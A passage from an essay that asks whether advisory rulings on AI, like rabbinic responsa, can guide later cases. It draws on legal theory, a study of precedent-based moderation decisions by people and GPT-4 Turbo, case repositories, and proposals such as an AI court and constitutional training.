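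The Chamber had worried about this in 2025, when Richards asked the White House to have the department clarify or revise its 2024 guidance on compliance programmes, which already treated the management of AI risks as a factor in charging decisions. The new memo meets part of that request by stating that the department applies long-standing legal principles to AI. Because the memo is still general guidance, a company that deploys an AI agent can read what prosecutors will look for, but has to judge for itself whether its controls are good enough.

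## Whether rulings can guide people who share no interpretive tradition

A company that gets a written answer about its AI product can use that answer even if no one else understands it. Other companies benefit only if they can tell from the published answer how the authority would treat their own, slightly different products. Rabbis often draw such conclusions from responsa. A sceptic can reply that rabbis are able to do this because they share an interpretive tradition, which AI companies and their regulators lack.

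### The objection in four steps

1. A ruling guides later cases only if its readers agree on what made it right.
2. Readers can agree on that only if they share texts, methods of argument and training, as readers of responsa do.
3. AI regulators, companies and the public do not share these things.
4. Rulings on AI would therefore pile up without telling anyone how to decide the next case.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Three American scholars who were not writing about AI provide the best support for the argument.

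The law professor Robert Cover argued in "Nomos and Narrative" (1983) that no set of legal rules exists apart from the stories that give it meaning. Levine (1998) notes how heavily Cover relied on Jewish sources, including the biblical law of inheritance. Deuteronomy tells a father to give his firstborn son a double share, even if he prefers a younger one. In Genesis, however, younger sons repeatedly overtake their elder brothers, as Isaac does Ishmael and Jacob does Esau, and this turns out to be God's plan. Someone who knew only the rule would not understand what breaking it meant to people raised on both the rule and the stories. The AI Act has been in force only since 2024, and hardly any stories have grown up around it.

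The literary theorist Stanley Fish thought that readers learn what to see in a text from the group that trained them, which he called an interpretive community. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), he describes leaving a reading list, a column of surnames, on a blackboard. He told his next class, which was studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that the list was a poem. The students readily interpreted it, taking "Jacobs" as a reference to Jacob's ladder and "Rosenbaum" as a rose tree representing the Virgin Mary.

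People read advisory rulings differently too, as the reactions to NHTSA's letter to Google showed. But Fish's students learned their way of reading in a course, so an interpretive community can form fairly quickly if someone teaches its members a shared way of reading.

Stone's *In Pursuit of the Counter-Text* (1993) examined how Cover and later American theorists used Jewish law. They admired it because it stayed coherent while tolerating different interpretations and practices, and because it rested on a community's commitment rather than state power. Stone argued that this was possible only because the system is religious. Both the interpreter and the person who obeys stand in a relationship to God, and she concluded that no secular theory of justice could readily serve the same function in American law. She was not hostile to the theorists' wider project, and in a later book review, *Saiman's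 Halakhah*, she regretted that American scholars celebrated law as part of culture only "for all too brief a time".

Stone's argument is strongest against people who hoped that law could hold a divided society together without much help from the state. But an authority that issues advisory rulings usually has the state behind it. Drawing partly on Joseph Karo, who wrote the Shulchan Aruch, Cover distinguished communities that educate their members into a shared way of life from legal orders that hold strangers together by enforcing the same rules on all of them. In the second kind of order, a company can obey the AI Act without believing in it.

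But enforcement only makes people follow rulings that clearly apply to them. A firm whose agent trains nurses can't work out from the threat of a fine whether a ruling on the haulage firm's agent covers its own.

### Following a ruling without agreeing with it

The Talmud's story about the disputed oven is a counterexample to the first premise, because the majority's ruling stood even after a voice from heaven declared Rabbi Eliezer right. Luban (2004) recounts the details in *The Coiled Serpent of Argument*. Someone had sliced the oven into rings and cemented them back together, and the rabbis disagreed about whether the usual purity laws applied. Before the voice spoke, a carob tree had jumped a hundred cubits and water had flowed upstream in support of Eliezer. The other rabbis replied that trees and aqueducts prove nothing. Rabbi Jeremiah later explained that the Torah says to follow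 the majority.

The rabbis only had to agree on who was entitled to make the ruling, not on what made it right. Luban also mentions a less dramatic case, in which a legal question has several acceptable answers and a court can usefully pick one because society needs a single answer. Companies that want to know whether a training agent is high-risk are often in this position, and many would accept either answer if it were clear.

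The story also gives the objection some support. The verse Jeremiah cited warns against following a crowd to do wrong, and a reader without rabbinic training would hardly find majority rule in it. The vote settled the status of only one kind of oven, so somebody with a broken jar glued back together would need to know which features of the oven had mattered.

The first premise is therefore too strong. People can follow a ruling on its own facts without agreeing on the reasons for it, but to apply it to different facts, they need some agreement about which differences are important.

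### How much agreement is enough

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks people need little in common to accept the same rulings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses his idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result and a narrow reason for it while disagreeing about deeper principles. For example, most people would agree that an internet service should treat children differently from adults, though they might explain why in different ways. Sunstein sees this as a strength of legal reasoning because judges with opposed moral views can still decide cases together, and later judges can compare new cases with the old ones.

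Two officials could agree in the same way about the haulage firm. Suppose one thinks the law should protect people's livelihoods and the other thinks it should protect them from constant monitoring. Both would call the training agent high-risk if managers used its scores to decide promotions. But if another firm's agent watched its workers all day and showed the results only to the workers, the first official would see little danger and the second would see a great deal. Their agreement on the earlier case would not help them decide the new one. Similarly, rabbis who had banned electric lamps for different reasons no longer agreed when LEDs replaced glowing filaments.

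Sunstein himself recognised a more general difficulty. Any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so comparing them requires a theory of which similarities are relevant, and the comparison cannot supply that theory. A critic can add that analogy will fail in the hardest cases, where no past case is very similar and a judge can pick whichever comparison leads to the preferred result.

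As Caputo explains, Sunstein replied that general principles constrain judges even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared this with compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein thinks the comparison was an afterthought and that Holmes relied on a very broad principle of public welfare without testing it against other cases. That is a fair criticism of Holmes, but it does not show how to choose between two careful analogies. Sunstein later conceded that some theory is necessary.

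The gap matters less for advisory rulings than for a fixed collection of old cases, because the second firm can ask the authority for a ruling. The authority would then have to decide whether monitoring alone is enough, but it could do so without first settling the purpose of the whole law. This depends on the authority continuing to answer requests, and the SEC's staff stopped answering them for shareholder proposals.

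An authority can also make its rulings easier to apply to new cases by naming the facts that decided them. For example, it could write, "High-risk, because managers use the scores in promotion decisions." The nurse-training firm could then check whether its own scores are used that way, and both officials could sign the ruling.

### Whether the tradition has to come first

Rabbinic tradition is less harmonious than the second premise implies. Luban describes the Mishnah as a series of fragmentary arguments, many unresolved, and says nobody knows whether its compilers meant it as a code, a schoolbook or something else. The Talmud also often leaves its debates open. Printed editions surround the text with two medieval commentaries, so students learn the law by reading people who argue about it. Rabbis still disagree in their rulings on electricity and chatbots.

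Rabbis share a stock of cases and an understanding of what counts as a good reply. When Karelitz compared closing a circuit to building, Auerbach could answer that it was more like closing a door, and other poskim could judge which comparison was better. They did not all agree, but nobody had to explain to them why building was relevant. This suggests a weaker version of the second premise, in which readers need to recognise the same kinds of argument but need not agree on what made a ruling right.

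Rulings can also produce such habits. American securities lawyers, for example, learned to read no-action letters by collecting and comparing them. H.L.A. Hart described a similar process in courts. In Caputo's summary, judges settle a rule's doubtful cases one at a time, and the accumulated decisions make the rule's meaning more definite for whoever decides next.

No-action letters and responsa both added to a training that their readers already shared. Securities lawyers had all studied law before they saw their first no-action letter, and the rabbis who wrote the earliest surviving responsa already had the Talmud. The history of the letters therefore does not prove that a tradition can start from nothing.

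For the same reason, the third premise is only partly true. European lawyers who advise on AI have read the same Act and many of the same judgments, and a good number worked on data protection first. They could probably use a series of reasoned rulings within a few years. Engineers are in a weaker position because some of the Act's terms mean something else in the rules they already know. An employee who suspects that a training agent has marked them unfairly may know neither the law nor the technology.

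Readers of a ruling need different things from it. Most people who write to a posek want to know what to do, and only the scholars who come later have to weigh his reasons. A regulator could likewise give the asker a plain answer, explain the reasoning for lawyers and add a short summary for the people the product affects. The lawyers might then form their own interpretive tradition, with everyone else relying on them to explain it. That would be enough for later rulings to build on earlier ones, but it would favour companies that can afford specialist advice.

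### An experiment with Reddit comments

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang 2025, first circulated in 2023) tested whether past decisions guide people and language models better than written rules. The participants needed no legal training. One task was to decide whether a moderator should keep or remove a comment on the discussion site Reddit. The other was to rate how toxic a social media post was on a scale from 1 to 5.

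For the first task, the researchers recruited 35 people who used one of three Reddit communities. For the second, they recruited 60 online survey workers who had seen toxic posts, and divided them by whether they had also been targeted by such posts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the relevant group's earlier decision. In the Reddit task, this was what the moderators had done with the comment. In the toxicity task, it was the average rating from earlier raters with the same kind of experience.

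Some participants worked from written rules or guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases most similar in meaning to the new one, as measured by a language model, with the decision in each. They marked the cases they thought applied, and the researchers took the most common decision among the marked cases as the answer. The researchers then tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with both procedures. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using past cases instead of rules.

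| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games, about video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus, about COVID-19 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole, about personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The researchers suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient even in ambiguous cases, which leaves precedents less to clarify.

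These results are evidence against the second premise, at least for everyday judgements. The survey workers had little in common beyond their experience of online abuse, yet they could pick out useful precedents. A language model that belonged to none of the groups could too, although its training data probably included a great deal of Reddit. The human results from Reddit are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose people who already used the communities and presumably knew their habits.

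Another result supports the objection. After marking the relevant cases, participants also made their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who worked from rules. Accuracy improved only when the marked cases determined the answer. A responsum is only persuasive, and a posek's training helps him decide how much weight to give it. People without such training may do better with binding precedents. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made from rules, while binding precedents made no significant difference.

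The study was small. The participants from r/Coronavirus, for example, judged only one batch of ten comments. The researchers also drew the precedents and the new cases at random from the same collection, so many of the new cases probably had close matches among the precedents, whereas a company usually asks for an advisory ruling because no precedent closely matches its product.

The number of precedents may matter too. When the researchers simulated showing only one or three past cases, accuracy became unpredictable, though the drops were not statistically significant. In some groups accuracy levelled off at three or five cases, while in r/Games it was still rising at ten. If an authority has issued only a few rulings, they may therefore offer little reliable guidance.

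Accuracy here meant agreement with past decisions, which can be unfair. If moderators had been harsher on newcomers, using their precedents well would have reproduced the harshness. The precedents also came without reasons, the part of a responsum that later rabbis argue about most. The experiment would be worth repeating with a sentence of explanation attached to each decision. GPT-4 Turbo could not process all the precedents at once, so the researchers never tested how a model would use them if it were free to disagree. Current models can process far more text, so that test would be easy to run.

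### Building a repository of cases

Chen and Zhang also worked on a proposal for creating precedents on purpose. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, wanted to help AI systems decide what kind of answer to give when people ask for legal advice. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect real or realistic questions. The researchers started with 33, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal advice.
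2. Ask experts which facts would change their view of a good answer. Twenty legal experts, mainly American and British lawyers, discussed this in six online workshops in August 2023.
3. Have a language model write variations of each question in which one of those facts changes.
4. Ask members of the public to improve the new cases and judge which answers are appropriate.

One of the questions came from the owner of a mobile game company who collected and sold players' data and wanted a legal strategy. The experts considered five types of reply, ranging from a warning that the question broke the AI's content policy to a detailed answer that cited particular laws. They said their choice would depend on factors such as where the company operated, whether children played the games and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the question, in which the advertisers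 collected no data, collected data but kept it to themselves, or collected data and shared it with the company.

This method addresses the problem of relevant similarity more directly than the Reddit experiment does. Readers do not have to guess which facts matter, because experts have named them and the cases show what happens when each one changes. A regulator could do the same in an advisory ruling by adding what it would have told the haulage firm if managers had seen the scores, or if the training had led to a public certificate. Most agencies refuse to answer hypothetical questions from companies, but this method does not require a company to ask them.

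Feng and colleagues present the repository as a way to supplement general principles rather than replace them. They also acknowledge an old complaint that a clever reasoner can manipulate reasoning from cases. Theologians and lawyers practised this method, called casuistry, from the fourteenth century to the seventeenth, and later scholars rejected it for that reason. A repository makes manipulation harder if it includes inconvenient variations of a case as well as convenient ones.

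Caputo, who began working with the same team after drafting his essay, objects to the role of the experts. If lawyers choose the facts that vary, the cases will reflect what lawyers notice. Employees might want to know whether a training agent works equally well for people who speak another language at home, but a repository designed by lawyers might never include that fact. Caputo would let people deliberate about principles first and have a language model generate a wide range of cases from those principles. That would bring in more points of view, but somebody would have to sort through many variations that make no difference to anyone.

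### A court for AI

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the law professor Abiri (2024) has a more ambitious plan for who should write the precedents. He starts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. He argues that a company cannot give its own principles democratic authority, because they do not come from the shared life of a political community. In his proposal, citizens would contribute ideas for a national AI constitution, a smaller group would draft it and the public would vote on the result. Developers of the most advanced models would then have to train those models on it.

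An "AI Court" would interpret the constitution. Anyone who believed an AI system had violated it could sue, and the court would keep its decisions in a public repository. Developers would use these decisions to train later models, which could also cite the precedents they relied on. For instance, if the court had found that a lending system wrongly rejected qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, the next model could learn to avoid similar discrimination.

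The example also shows why relevant similarity remains a problem. Upstart's model used the average test scores at applicants' colleges. A model trained on the first decision might or might not treat colleges like neighbourhoods, and nobody could be sure until it had made some loans. The court could explain that the fault lay in judging people by a group they belonged to, or in using data that stood in for race. These explanations would lead to different results for other kinds of data.

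Abiri expects companies, campaigners and ordinary citizens to argue about the court's decisions, and hopes they will develop a common language by doing so, even if they start with no shared way of interpreting the constitution. Constitutional courts give this hope some support, since lawyers and campaigners learn to frame their claims in the terms of earlier judgments. But those courts have an established profession and a political community around them. Abiri also cites Chen and Zhang as evidence that precedents can make decisions more consistent, but their study involved a few dozen people judging Reddit comments, which is a weak basis for a national court.

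The court would also be of limited use to a company asking about a planned product. It would hear complaints about systems already in use, and its precedents would mostly affect models not yet trained, because retraining existing ones is expensive. Abiri suggests the law could protect developers who can show they trained a model properly. That would resemble reliance protection, but it would cover the training method and leave open whether a particular use was lawful. He calls the proposal a thought experiment, and it depends on Constitutional AI working as well as its developers say.

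### Joining principles to cases

Caputo's main claim in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (first version 2024) is that judges and AI models face the same task of extending past material to situations that nobody described in advance. He compares the Constitutional AI training method to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in the best moral light. He compares training on cases to Sunstein's reasoning by analogy.

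Caputo finds both principles and cases incomplete as guides for a model. A principle such as fairness does not tell a model what to do in a new situation. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what was "good for humanity". It performed well, but they warned that they had left the model to decide what the phrase meant. Its idea of the good would come from its training data and reflect a particular culture. Cases are more specific, but a model can extend them in too many ways.

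Caputo proposes combining principles with judgments about specific situations. People would choose principles, and a language model would write situations in which those principles applied or conflicted. The same people would then judge the situations. If supporters of different principles chose the same answer, developers could treat it as a fixed point and train models on it. Caputo also wants higher-level principles for conflicts between values, including protection for minorities. He points out that when Anthropic asked about a thousand people to help write a constitution, it kept the principles that most of them supported and left out those of a dissenting group.

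Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude explains why the model should act in certain ways, whereas the older one listed separate principles. These explanations may make Claude's behaviour in new situations easier to predict, but they do not show how Anthropic would apply them to a doubtful case. Worked examples would help to show this.

Caputo's combined method could also help a regulator before it issued any rulings. Lawyers, engineers and employees could each judge the same twenty versions of the training agent. The regulator could publish a short ruling with a narrow reason where they agreed, and explain itself more fully where they disagreed, because outsiders would be likely to misread the ruling. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out which of his suggestions work. His method also faces the difficulty with the two officials, because people who agree on a case for different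 reasons may disagree about the next one. Testing conflicting cases in advance would reveal some of those disagreements, but only for products that somebody had already imagined.
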